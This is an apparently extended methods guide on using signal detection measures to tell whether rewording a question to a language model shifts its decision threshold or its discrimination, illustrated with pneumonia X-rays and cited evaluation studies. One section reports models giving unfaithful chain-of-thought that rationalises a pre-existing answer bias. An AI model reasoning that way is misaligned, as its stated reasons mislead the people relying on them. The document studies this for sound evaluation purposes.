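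Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with a slope of 0.5 alongside d' when no ratings are available. But Levi and colleagues found that a fixed slope works only when it matches the actual slope. They estimate the slope in each condition from at least three operating points and use the average slope for both conditions. A fixed slope is still useful as a check. If d' differs between two wordings but d_a at a slope of 0.5 or 0.6 doesn't, the evidence for a change in discrimination is weak.

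### Temperature and the quality of a model's errors

Cacioli found unequal spread in language models too. He gave 8,000 factual questions to two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and to the base version of Llama-3-8B. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 answers in total. The "finding" was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's words.

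The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was 0.54 to 0.63 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.78 to 0.84 in the base model. Cacioli suggests that models' right answers range from well learned to barely learned, while their wrong answers vary less.

| Model (5,000 trivia questions) | AUC at 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
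|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.81 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.76 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.75 | 0.86 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The AUC here is only the chance that a right answer has a higher log-probability than a wrong one, so it could rise while the models gave fewer right answers.

Raising the temperature can raise AUC while lowering accuracy. The model writes more improbable answers, and many of these are wrong and easy to identify by their low log-probability. In an invented example, a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right at a low temperature, and log-probability separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75. At a high temperature, 250 of the right answers become improbable wrong ones, each of which has a 95% chance of ranking below a right answer. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls from 60% to 35%,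 while AUC rises to (400 × 0.75 + 250 × 0.95)/650, or about 0.83. AUC rises only because the new errors are easy to identify, and log-probability is no better at identifying the old ones.

Changing the wording of a question leaves the X-rays and their labels the same, so the AUC of the yes-no margin is computed on the same positive and negative cases under every wording. When the evaluator scores the model's confidence in its own answers, the sets can differ, because a new wording can change which answers are right. An evaluator can check for this by counting the right answers under each wording. If the counts differ, the two AUCs describe different sets of cases.

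Cacioli's d_a values need more caution than his AUCs. The formula printed in his paper has s × z(H) − z(FA) in the last bracket, with s defined as above. In the pneumonia example, that version gives 1.77 at one threshold and 0.78 at the other, so it is even more sensitive to the threshold than d' is. A related paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), has the standard form.

Cacioli's fitted values also don't agree with his AUCs. At a temperature of 1, he reports a d_a of 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and concludes that Mistral is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a d_a of 1.97 implies an AUC of about 0.92, and Mistral's measured AUC was 0.71, lower than Llama's 0.77. Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how he grouped the log-probabilities, while the AUC does not.

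The c values aren't thresholds in the usual sense, because *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* points out that in this kind of test a model always gives an answer and never reports that something is absent. The slopes come from only three small models, so they may not hold for larger models or for questions about images.

### When nearly every answer is the same

If a model gives the same answer to every question, its answers contain no information about discrimination, but its margins may. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to every logic problem, but its margins still contained information about discrimination.

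A model that is only close to this point is easier to misjudge, because the formulas still produce reasonable-looking numbers. For example, a model with a d' of 1.5 and a very low threshold (c = −3), tested on 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 without, would typically report pneumonia in all of the first group and 99 of the second. After the usual correction, these counts give a d' of 0.4 and a c of −2.4. The model seems to have lost most of its ability to tell the two groups apart, when only its threshold is wrong.

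That correction is called the *log-linear* rule. It turns 24 hits in 24 cases into a hit rate of 24.5/25, or 98%. Another common rule replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases.

Neither rule recovers the true rate, and both make the result depend on the number of cases. A model with 50% hits and no false alarms has a d' of 2.3 if the test includes 50 healthy patients and 3.1 if it includes 500. In *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, a study of human memory, the highest possible d' was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another, only because the second had fewer trials. The evaluator should therefore test both wordings on the same number of cases of each kind. The evaluator should also apply the log-linear rule to every condition, as *Search efforts and face recognition* did, not only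 to those with extreme rates.

In their FLIPACT test of when models should act, Dong and colleagues treated a threshold as estimable only if the response curve was steep enough and the standard error of the threshold was no more than 2 steps of evidence. If the estimate fell outside the range of evidence in the test, they reported only that it was above +3 or below −3. Of 39 models without reasoning, 27 had an estimable threshold and 21 had one inside the range.

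If an evaluator has only yes-or-no answers, and more than about 95% of them are the same after recoding, it is better to report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the direction of the threshold instead of d'. The AUC of the yes-no margin can then show whether the model has any evidence to work with.

### Confidence in words

When a model doesn't return probabilities, evaluators can ask it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 after each "yes" or "no". This gives ten levels, from a confident "no" to a confident "yes", and therefore nine points on the ROC curve, but models tend to use few of the levels.

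Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right.

Small models can be worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that seven such models gave a confidence of at least 95 for 92% of their answers on average, and two never gave one below 50. A scale with ten verbal categories did not help because it disrupted the answers themselves, and accuracy fell below 5% in most of the models.

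When a score takes only a few values, its ROC curve has large gaps, and an evaluator can't choose a threshold inside them. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, when it classified texts as safe or unsafe. The two ranked the texts similarly, with a correlation above 0.8. But with reasoning turned off and false alarms limited to 1%, token probabilities caught 31% of the unsafe texts and stated confidence caught only 10%.

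The wording may also change how a model uses a rating scale. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Claude's stated confidence followed the instruction's framing more than its knowledge. A difference between two wordings could therefore come from how the model uses the ratings rather than from the evidence.

Counting the distinct ratings and the share of answers at the most common one is enough to reveal the problem. Token probabilities are better than ratings where they are available. Where they aren't, a scale from 0 to 20 may help a little. It gave more informative ratings than a scale from 0 to 100 in every model Dai and Wang tested, although the gain was small for GPT-5.2. Cacioli suggests discarding a set of ratings if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of the midpoint.

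### When the model reasons before it answers

All the measures so far assume that two wordings give the model the same evidence. This assumption is less certain when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the final yes-no margin depends on what it has written. If the wording changes the reasoning, it may also change the evidence.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 tries. When the question was reversed, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200, and one of those answers included the claim that "south of" has no practical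 meaning for places so far apart. In other pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The share of such pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Both models are now old.

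They consider two explanations. The model may lean towards an answer from the start and then find reasons for it, which would count as an answer-word preference here. Or the wording may change which facts the model recalls, so that it weighs different evidence. They favor the first, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began, but they haven't ruled out the second.

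Reasoning also changes the shape of the ROC curve. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally raised accuracy and the AUC but pushed scores towards 0 and 1, for wrong answers as well as right ones. In one example, the probability a model assigned to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

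The two curves therefore cross, which a single number such as the AUC or d_a cannot show. An evaluator who cares about strict thresholds should compare hit rates at the same low false-alarm rate. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning worked well in Chegini and colleagues' tests of whether answers were faithful to a source.

An instruction that appears to concern only the threshold can also change how a model ranks the cases when it reasons. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain. On one set of texts, this raised the hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1%. They reset the threshold each time to allow 1% false alarms, so adding the same constant to every score could not have changed the hit rate. The instruction must have changed which texts got the highest scores.

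An evaluator can test whether reasoning is responsible for a difference between two wordings by measuring the margin before the reasoning starts and again after it ends. If the recoded margins agree at the start and differ at the end, the difference arose in the reasoning. Each run samples only one line of reasoning, so the evaluator needs to run each question several times and average the margins for each X-ray before calculating the AUC. If the margins aren't available, the evaluator can use the share of runs in which the model reports the finding as a rougher measure of the evidence.

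## How can an evaluator test which of the two a wording has changed?

An evaluator can give the model the same cases under both wordings, then estimate its threshold and discrimination under each. Showing that the threshold moved usually takes little data, but showing that discrimination stayed the same takes much more.

### The cases and the prompts

The model has to judge the same cases under every wording, because d' depends on how hard the cases are. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the d' values changed. The set needs cases with and without the finding, preferably in equal numbers, because the scarcer kind limits the precision of both measures. The evaluator should start a new session for each answer and keep any hints about the patient the same.

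A full set of prompts varies three things:

| What varies | Versions | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the question | Presence, absence | Whether c or d' changes |
| Answer format | "Yes or no"; "no or yes"; A for yes and B for no; B for yes and A for no | Whether a change in c follows the answer words or their order |
| Phrasing | Five matched pairs | Whether the result holds beyond one sentence |

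These combine into 40 prompts, so testing 400 cases requires 16,000 short answers. The two questions in a matched pair differ in little besides their direction, as in "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" and "Is this X-ray free of pneumonia?"

Results from a single phrasing can be misleading. In the reversed questions that Dong and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B were reluctant to endorse a tool when asked whether using it was "unwise" or "a mistake", but both readily endorsed it when asked whether the person should "avoid" it. An evaluator who had tried only "avoid" would have drawn the opposite conclusion about both models.

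The answer format can also affect measured discrimination. When Dong and colleagues ranked 16 models by discrimination, ordinary rephrasings hardly changed the order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94), but lettered options with "no" first lowered the correlation to 0.58. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. The evaluator should therefore compare answer formats separately instead of counting them as extra phrasings.

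It is best to choose the main comparison before seeing any answers. Messing cites a re-analysis in which someone free to pick the model and prompt could have reversed the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

### A verdict and a graded score

The evaluator needs both a verdict and a graded score from each answer. The verdicts give the operating point, and the scores give the ROC curve. Radiology studies often collect both. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, each reader gave every case a continuous score and decided whether to recall the patient.

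An evaluator who looks only at verdicts can infer a change in discrimination that didn't happen. After Dong and colleagues made Qwen3-8B more ready to act, its d' rose by 0.72 on a test of whether it had enough information to answer a question, but the AUC of its margins fell by about 0.01. The d' rose because the threshold had moved along a curve with a slope of 1.42, while the d' formula assumes a slope of 1.

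To get the margins, they recorded the 20 most likely tokens at each of the first four positions of the answer and used the first position where the model had written an answer word. They accepted a model's margins on a test only if the signs of the margins matched at least 99% of the model's written answers. This check is worth copying, but this way of getting margins can lose data. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, it yielded no usable answer word in 959 of 1,878 examples.

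If a model returns no probabilities, the evaluator can use confidence ratings or repeated runs instead. Repeated runs need a temperature above zero, because at zero they mostly return the same answer.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

A program usually turns the model's text into "yes" or "no", and the program's rules can affect the result more than the wording does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing the rule for extracting answers raised one model's score on math problems from 23% to 57%, although the model's output was identical. A person should therefore check a sample of the program's decisions. Cacioli did this for 1,200 answers and found that his scoring had marked about 30% of the correct ones as wrong.

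An evaluator needs to count refusals separately because a new wording can cause them. A prompt asking for caution led two of the models Cacioli tested to refuse 10.6% and 8.0% of questions, while c hardly changed. If the evaluator drops those questions, the two wordings are no longer compared on the same cases. Counting them as "finding not reported" instead makes the threshold look stricter.

*From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which keeps every missing answer and calculates the result for the best and worst values those answers could have had. Suppose a model reads 200 X-rays with pneumonia and 200 without, and gives 120 hits, 20 false alarms and 10 unreadable answers in each group. The hit rate could be between 60% and 65% and the false-alarm rate between 10% and 15%, so d' could be between 1.29 and 1.67. Even with only 5% of the answers missing,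 that range is wide enough to hide a meaningful change in discrimination.

### A worked example

Now suppose that every answer is readable and that the model gives these results for the same 400 X-rays. (The counts are invented.)

| | Presence question | Absence question, recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 200 with pneumonia | 120 (60%) | 172 (86%) |
| False alarms, of 200 without | 20 (10%) | 64 (32%) |
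| Accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.31 |

The log-linear correction would change d' and c by only about 0.01, so the table leaves it out.

Before interpreting these figures, the evaluator should check how the verdicts on individual X-rays changed. If every X-ray reported as pneumonia under the presence question is also reported under the absence question, then the model answered "no" to both questions about all 96 X-rays whose verdict changed, 52 with pneumonia and 44 without. A moved threshold or a preference for "no" would produce this pattern. If the model instead answered "yes" to both questions about many X-rays, especially those with obvious pneumonia, polarity errors would be a more likely explanation.

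Totals can hide such changes because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 math problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

The earlier formulas give an evidence threshold, t, of about 0.10 and a preference for "no", b, of about 0.41. But b could also include a real difference between the thresholds for the two questions, and the lettered formats help separate that difference from the preference for "no".

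Suppose the c values with letter answers, averaged over both letter assignments, are +0.25 and −0.05. Half the difference is then 0.15, so about 0.26 of the original 0.41 was tied to the words "yes" and "no". The remaining 0.15 means the model needs somewhat more evidence to affirm whatever the question names, as people seemed to in Mill and O'Connor's memory tests.

#### How certain are the estimates?

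The usual approximation for the standard error of d' is

SE(d')² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (n₀ × φ(z(FA))²)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases with and without the finding, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The standard error of c is half that of d'.

In the example, the standard errors of the two d' values are 0.15 and 0.14. If the two wordings had been tested on different X-rays, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.15² + 0.14²), or about 0.21, for d' and about 0.10 for c. The shift in c, 0.82, is therefore about eight standard errors. The difference in d' is close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.4.

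The precision of d' also depends on where the threshold is. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, gives an example with 14 trials of each kind. An observer with a neutral threshold and one with a lax threshold both have a d' of about 1.1, but the standard error is 0.50 for the first and 0.61 for the second. By the usual test, only the first would count as better than chance. The approximation behind that test is poor for samples this small, and Schwarz recommends an exact method based on odds ratios instead.

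Because both wordings are tested on the same X-rays, an evaluator can get a more accurate interval by *bootstrapping*. A program randomly draws 200 X-rays with pneumonia and 200 without it, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers about each X-ray together. It then recalculates every measure and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If some patients have several X-rays, the program should draw patients instead. Dong and colleagues similarly drew whole situations, each with all its questions.

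Pairing each item's answers under the two wordings usually narrows the intervals for differences. If the 96 changes all went in one direction, as above, the 95% interval for the difference in d' would shrink to about ±0.30, and b would be 0.41 ± 0.07. The interval for t would widen, because t is an average and errors shared by both wordings don't cancel out. It would be 0.10 ± 0.12, so t may well be zero.

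These calculations assume that the evidence is equally spread for both kinds of X-ray. With the slope of 0.6 that Sterchi and colleagues used for baggage screening, the same counts would give a d_a of 1.24 for the presence question and 1.65 for the absence question. Discrimination would then have improved, even though the two d' values are nearly equal. An evaluator could use the yes-no margins to determine which slope is right.

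### Showing that discrimination stayed the same

The wording in the example may have reduced discrimination as well as moved the threshold. The difference in d' is not significant, but the data are consistent with a fall of almost 0.4. With a neutral threshold, a fall of 0.4 would lower the hit rate from about 78% to 71% and raise the false-alarm rate from 22% to 29%. In a small enough study, even a large loss of discrimination would not be statistically significant.

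An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The evaluator decides how large a difference would matter, such as 0.2 in d', and then tests whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of that size. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Both pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2, and not otherwise. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.36 if pairing is ignored, so the data do not establish equivalence.

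The table shows how to read some possible results with a margin of 0.2.

| 90% interval for the change in d' | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.05 to +0.15 | Discrimination is the same for practical purposes |
| −0.15 to −0.03 | It fell detectably, but by too little to matter |
| −0.33 to +0.36 | Undecided |
| −0.60 to −0.25 | It fell by enough to matter |

Results like those in the second row do occur, though they can be confusing. In *NOLLI* (2026), a test of models on English and Korean puzzles, the performance of four of the 12 models differed significantly between the languages. The differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, within the margin of 10.

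#### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on how much harm the model's errors would do in use. Near a neutral threshold, a drop of 0.2 in the example's d' means about three more misses per 100 patients with pneumonia and three more false alarms per 100 without it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points out of 100 on the grounds that it is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters.

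For models, Dong and colleagues used an AUC margin of 0.02, and Cacioli used 0.016, which he set by simulation before collecting data. Both are stricter than a margin of 0.2 in d', which corresponds to about 0.03 in AUC here.

People who claim equivalence rarely state a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with a margin set in advance. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a margin can report the smallest one at which the data would pass the equivalence test, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. That margin is about 0.36 in the example, or about 0.26 with the pairing described above.

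### How many cases it takes

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. An evaluator who ignores pairing would need about 830 X-rays of each kind to narrow the 95% interval for the difference in d' from about ±0.4 to ±0.2.

Even that is too few to rely on. If discrimination did not change, a study of that size would pass the equivalence test only about a quarter of the time, because the estimated change has to fall very close to zero. An 80% chance of passing requires about 1,850 X-rays of each kind, or about 970 with the pairing in the example.

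The number of cases comes from

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × SD / margin)²

where SD is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of cases of each kind. Singh's otherwise similar formula has 0.84 instead of 1.28. That value suits a study that has to pass only one of the two tests. When the true difference is zero, it gives about a 60% chance of passing both, not the 80% that Singh states, so his tables understate the cases needed by more than a quarter.

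Using yes-no margins can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. With 200 X-rays of each kind and an AUC of 0.86, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.019. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, because both wordings rank the X-rays similarly, the 95% interval for their difference is about ±0.023, equivalent to ±0.15 in d'. If discrimination didn't change, this study would pass the test with an equivalence margin of 0.2 in d' about two times in three. A study of this size using only yes-or-no answers could not pass, because even the paired 90% interval would be too wide to fit within ±0.2.

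### What radiologists do about differences between readers

So far, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of X-rays. When radiology researchers compare two imaging methods, the choice of radiologists adds more, because a difference found with five radiologists may not hold for another five. Researchers address this with *multi-reader, multi-case* studies, in which several radiologists read the same cases with each method. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, these studies typically have 4 to 10 readers and 25 to 100 cases of each kind.

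Pooling all the readings would treat five opinions about one patient as if they were about five different patients. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* mentions an older program designed for a single reader, which forced researchers to pool their observers. Newer methods treat both readers and cases as random samples, so the conclusions apply to similar readers and patients.

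The *Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz* method first works out how much each case contributes to each reader's AUC. It does this by leaving the cases out one at a time:

pseudo-value = N × AUC(all cases) − (N − 1) × AUC(without this case)

N is the total number of cases. An analysis of variance then estimates how much the pseudo-values vary between cases, between readers, and between readers' responses to the two imaging methods. If one method helps some readers and hinders others, the average difference between the methods becomes more uncertain. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used this approach to compare cardiologists' readings with and without AI assistance.

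The *Obuchowski–Rockette* method works directly with one AUC per reader and imaging method. The errors in these AUCs are correlated because all the readers see the same cases, and the method allows for this. The breast ultrasound study used this version. Stephen Hillis and colleagues later unified the two approaches.

### Prompts in place of readers

For a language model, the presence and absence questions can replace the two imaging methods, and the matched pairs of phrasings can replace the readers. The analysis then shows whether the difference between the questions would probably hold for other phrasings.

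More cases can't make up for too few phrasings. Leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, Messing's formula for the uncertainty in an average score is roughly

variance = σ²(cases)/N + σ²(phrasings)/V + σ²(cases × phrasings)/(N × V) + σ²(repeats)/(N × V × R)

with N cases, V phrasings and R repeated runs. Each σ² is the variance from one source, and the second term doesn't shrink however large N is.

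The same reasoning applies to a difference in d'. Suppose its standard error from the choice of X-rays is 0.15, and its standard deviation between phrasing pairs is 0.2. With one pair and 200 X-rays of each kind, the total standard error is 0.25. Using 4,000 X-rays of each kind lowers it to 0.20, but using five pairs with the original X-rays lowers it to about 0.17 and requires only a quarter as many answers.

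Phrasing doesn't always matter this much. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four prompt versions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. But none of those prompts was designed to test a reversed question. A small pilot study can show whether the evaluator should add more phrasings or more cases.

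#### Fitting everything at once

The evaluator can also analyze all the verdicts with one regression. Let f be +½ for an X-ray with pneumonia and −½ for one without it, and let w be 0 for the presence question and 1 for the absence question. Then

z(probability of reporting pneumonia) = −c + d' × f + w × (−Δc + Δd' × f)

For the presence question, this gives the earlier formulas for z(H) and z(FA). Δc and Δd' are the changes in c and d' that the absence question causes. The regression should also include random effects for X-rays and phrasing pairs, and let Δc and Δd' vary between pairs.

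*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) used a similar model for 32 human readers, with random effects for readers and patients, and also tested a version that let the effect of AI assistance vary between readers. Each reader judged only 25 of the 195 patients, whereas a language model can easily judge every case under every phrasing. Once the regression includes an effect for each X-ray, its coefficients are on a different scale from the d' and c calculated from overall rates, so the two shouldn't be compared.

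#### Where the analogy is weak

Prompts, unlike radiologists, don't belong to a population that a study can sample from. Five phrasings by one author may be more like one another than like the questions users will ask. Taking phrasings from several people or from real use would help, but the evaluator still has to say which kinds of question the result covers.

The same model also answers every phrasing, so the answers share its blind spots, as answers from independent readers would not. A result that holds across phrasings therefore applies only to that model. To extend it to other models, an evaluator has to test several, and models from one developer may behave too similarly to count as independent.

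Finally, only a few phrasings give a poor estimate of how much phrasings vary. A 95% interval usually extends 2 standard errors either way, but if the standard error comes from the variation between pairs, the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors with three pairs, 2.8 with five, and 2.3 with ten. Five pairs are therefore a reasonable minimum, and ten are noticeably better.

### What to report

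- The exact prompts, model settings and rules for reading answers.
- Hits, misses, false alarms, correct rejections, refusals and unreadable answers for each prompt.
- d' and c for each direction of the question, with intervals from resampling the cases, and the AUC where graded scores are available.
- The number of cases that changed verdict in each direction.
- The margin for discrimination, when the evaluator chose it, and the 90% interval for the difference.
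- The estimates of t and b, and how much of b remains when letters replace "yes" and "no".
- How much the results vary between phrasings.
- The answer to every prompt for every case, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different margin.

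## Should a misplaced threshold count against a model?

If an evaluator finds that a new wording shifted a model's threshold without changing its discrimination, there are two defensible ways to score the model.

On one view, a poor default threshold matters little because whoever installs the model can adjust it, so the ROC curve is the right measure of ability. On the other view, the model should be judged by the answers its users see. If a doctor gets "pneumonia" from one wording and "no pneumonia" from another for the same X-ray, the model is unreliable for that doctor, however well it ranks X-rays.

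The ROC curve estimates how well a model could perform once someone has set its threshold, while the model's answers show how it performs with its current threshold. These two measures can favor different models. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Model A has a d' of 2.0 and a c of +1.0, and model B has a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0. With these thresholds, A's errors are as bad as 470 false alarms and B's are as bad as 408. Moving A's c to 0 would reduce its total to 286, while B's threshold is already optimal. A hospital should therefore choose A if it can reset the threshold and B otherwise.

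Accuracy and the AUC both build in assumptions about the costs of errors. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking models by accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The AUC averages over many thresholds, but when scores are calibrated, each model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts, so two models in the same comparison can be judged by different trade-offs. They recommend net benefit when the costs are known, and averaging the cost of errors over a plausible range when only that range is known. Both recommendations assume that someone can set the threshold to suit the costs, which a person typing questions into a chatbot often can't do.

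### The best threshold for stated costs

The formula that explained why less-skilled radiologists might diagnose more pneumonia also gives the best threshold for a model. The model should report the finding when the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence is with the finding as without it, exceeds

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. In the equal-variance model, this puts the threshold at c = ln(β) / d'.

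If the prevalence is 0.1 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 9, and the best c for a model with a d' of 1.5 is 2.20/1.5, or about 1.46. If misses are nine times as bad as false alarms, β is 1 and the best c is 0. Both thresholds are correct for their purpose, though in 1,000 patients the model finds 24 of the 100 pneumonias and raises 12 false alarms with the stricter one, and finds 77 and raises 204 with the looser one.

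A change of wording could move this model's c from +0.5 to −0.5, as in the earlier example of 200 X-rays. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 1,000 patients, with one false alarm counted as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Best c | Cost at best c | Cost at c = +0.5 | Cost at c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 88 | 135 | 372 |
| 9 | 0 | 408 | 456 | 456 |
| 20 | −0.53 | 572 | 898 | 572 |

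The same shift nearly triples the cost in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and cuts it by over a third in the last. A researcher sorting old X-rays who considers both kinds of error equally bad should avoid the second wording, while an emergency department worried about missing pneumonia should prefer it. An evaluator who doesn't know how the classifications will be used can report that the threshold moved, but can't say which wording misplaced it.

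Accuracy can pick the wrong threshold even when the finding is present in half of the cases. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulate an observer with a d' of 2 who earns 10 points for each right answer, loses 15 for a false alarm and loses 1 for a miss. A c of 0 gives the highest accuracy, 84%, and 7.1 points per decision. A c of 0.4 gives 82% and 7.5 points. (The "cost" in the formula is the difference between the wrong answer and the right one, here 25 points for a false alarm and 11 for a miss.)

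Lynn and Barrett also stress that the best threshold depends on discrimination, because the formula divides by d'. If a wording lowers a model's d' from 1.5 to 1.0 in the equal-cost example, the best c rises from 1.46 to 2.20. So c should stay constant across wordings only if d' does too.

### A threshold that won't stay put

A simple reset works best when the threshold is always wrong by the same amount. A threshold that shifts with the wording is a bigger problem, because users word their questions however they like.

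Suppose the wording of half the questions sets the threshold c at +0.5 and the wording of the other half sets it at −0.5, regardless of the patient. Across all the questions, the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 25%, which gives a d' of 1.33. Under either wording alone, d' is 1.5. The overall d' is lower because the ROC curve bulges upward, so the midpoint between two points on the curve lies below it. If the two thresholds are +1 and −1, the overall d' falls to 0.94.

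An unstable threshold therefore looks like weaker discrimination to users as a group. A single correction can't fix this, because the two wordings need different constants.

This favors the users' side of the argument when people word their own questions to the model. A developer who uses a fixed prompt, can see the model's probabilities and can label some cases has much less reason to mark the model down.

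### Setting the threshold in words

Users without access to probabilities might still be able to set the threshold by telling the model what errors cost. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models follow such instructions consistently. They described the same decision in three ways. For a patient who might have chronic kidney disease, the prompts were equivalent to these:

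- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Anyone who minimizes expected cost should act at the same probability in all three, namely 1/(r + 1), where r is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. (These thresholds don't depend on prevalence, because the patient's probability already takes it into account.)

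The other two domains were games of Werewolf, in which the model decided whether to vote out a player who might be a werewolf, and forecasts of which condition in a social-science experiment would have the higher average outcome. Each domain had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Twelve prompts paired each of the three framings with each of the four ratios, one asked for a decision without stating any costs, and three asked how likely the event was.

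From these answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief for the model in each case, on the same scale as its stated probabilities. For each prompt, they then estimated the model's actual threshold, the degree of belief at which it would act half of the time, and compared it with the threshold the prompt called for.

Smolin and Wilder show these thresholds for three of the models. The threshold depended on the framing in the two weaker ones, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described another way. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the reluctance to bet irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion.

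The strongest models' answers were also consistent with each other. Beliefs inferred from one group of answers ranked the cases correctly for the other group about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. A user could therefore ask a strong model for a probability and apply a cut-off to it, without needing the model's internal scores.

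The threshold therefore seems easy to adjust after all, at least for strong models and decisions like these. But the study measured each threshold against the model's own stated probabilities, so a model that overestimated every patient's risk could follow the instructions perfectly and still screen too many people. In all three framings, "yes" also favored the same decision, so the results don't show whether a strong model keeps its threshold when the question asks about absence. The option to act was always listed first, so a bias toward the first option could have gone unnoticed.

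An instruction also can't give a model evidence it lacks. That may be why Claude's rule for uncertain cases didn't help it find misplaced devices in Güzel and colleagues' study of tubes and catheters.

### Comparing a model with radiologists

Many studies compare an AI system's ROC curve with the average hit and false-alarm rates of several radiologists. This puts the radiologists at a disadvantage for the same reason that mixing two wordings lowers a model's overall d'. Two radiologists with a d' of 1.5 and thresholds at +0.5 and −0.5 average 75% hits and 25% false alarms. A model with a d' of 1.4 would get 77% hits at that false-alarm rate, so it would seem to beat the average radiologist even though it discriminates worse than either radiologist.

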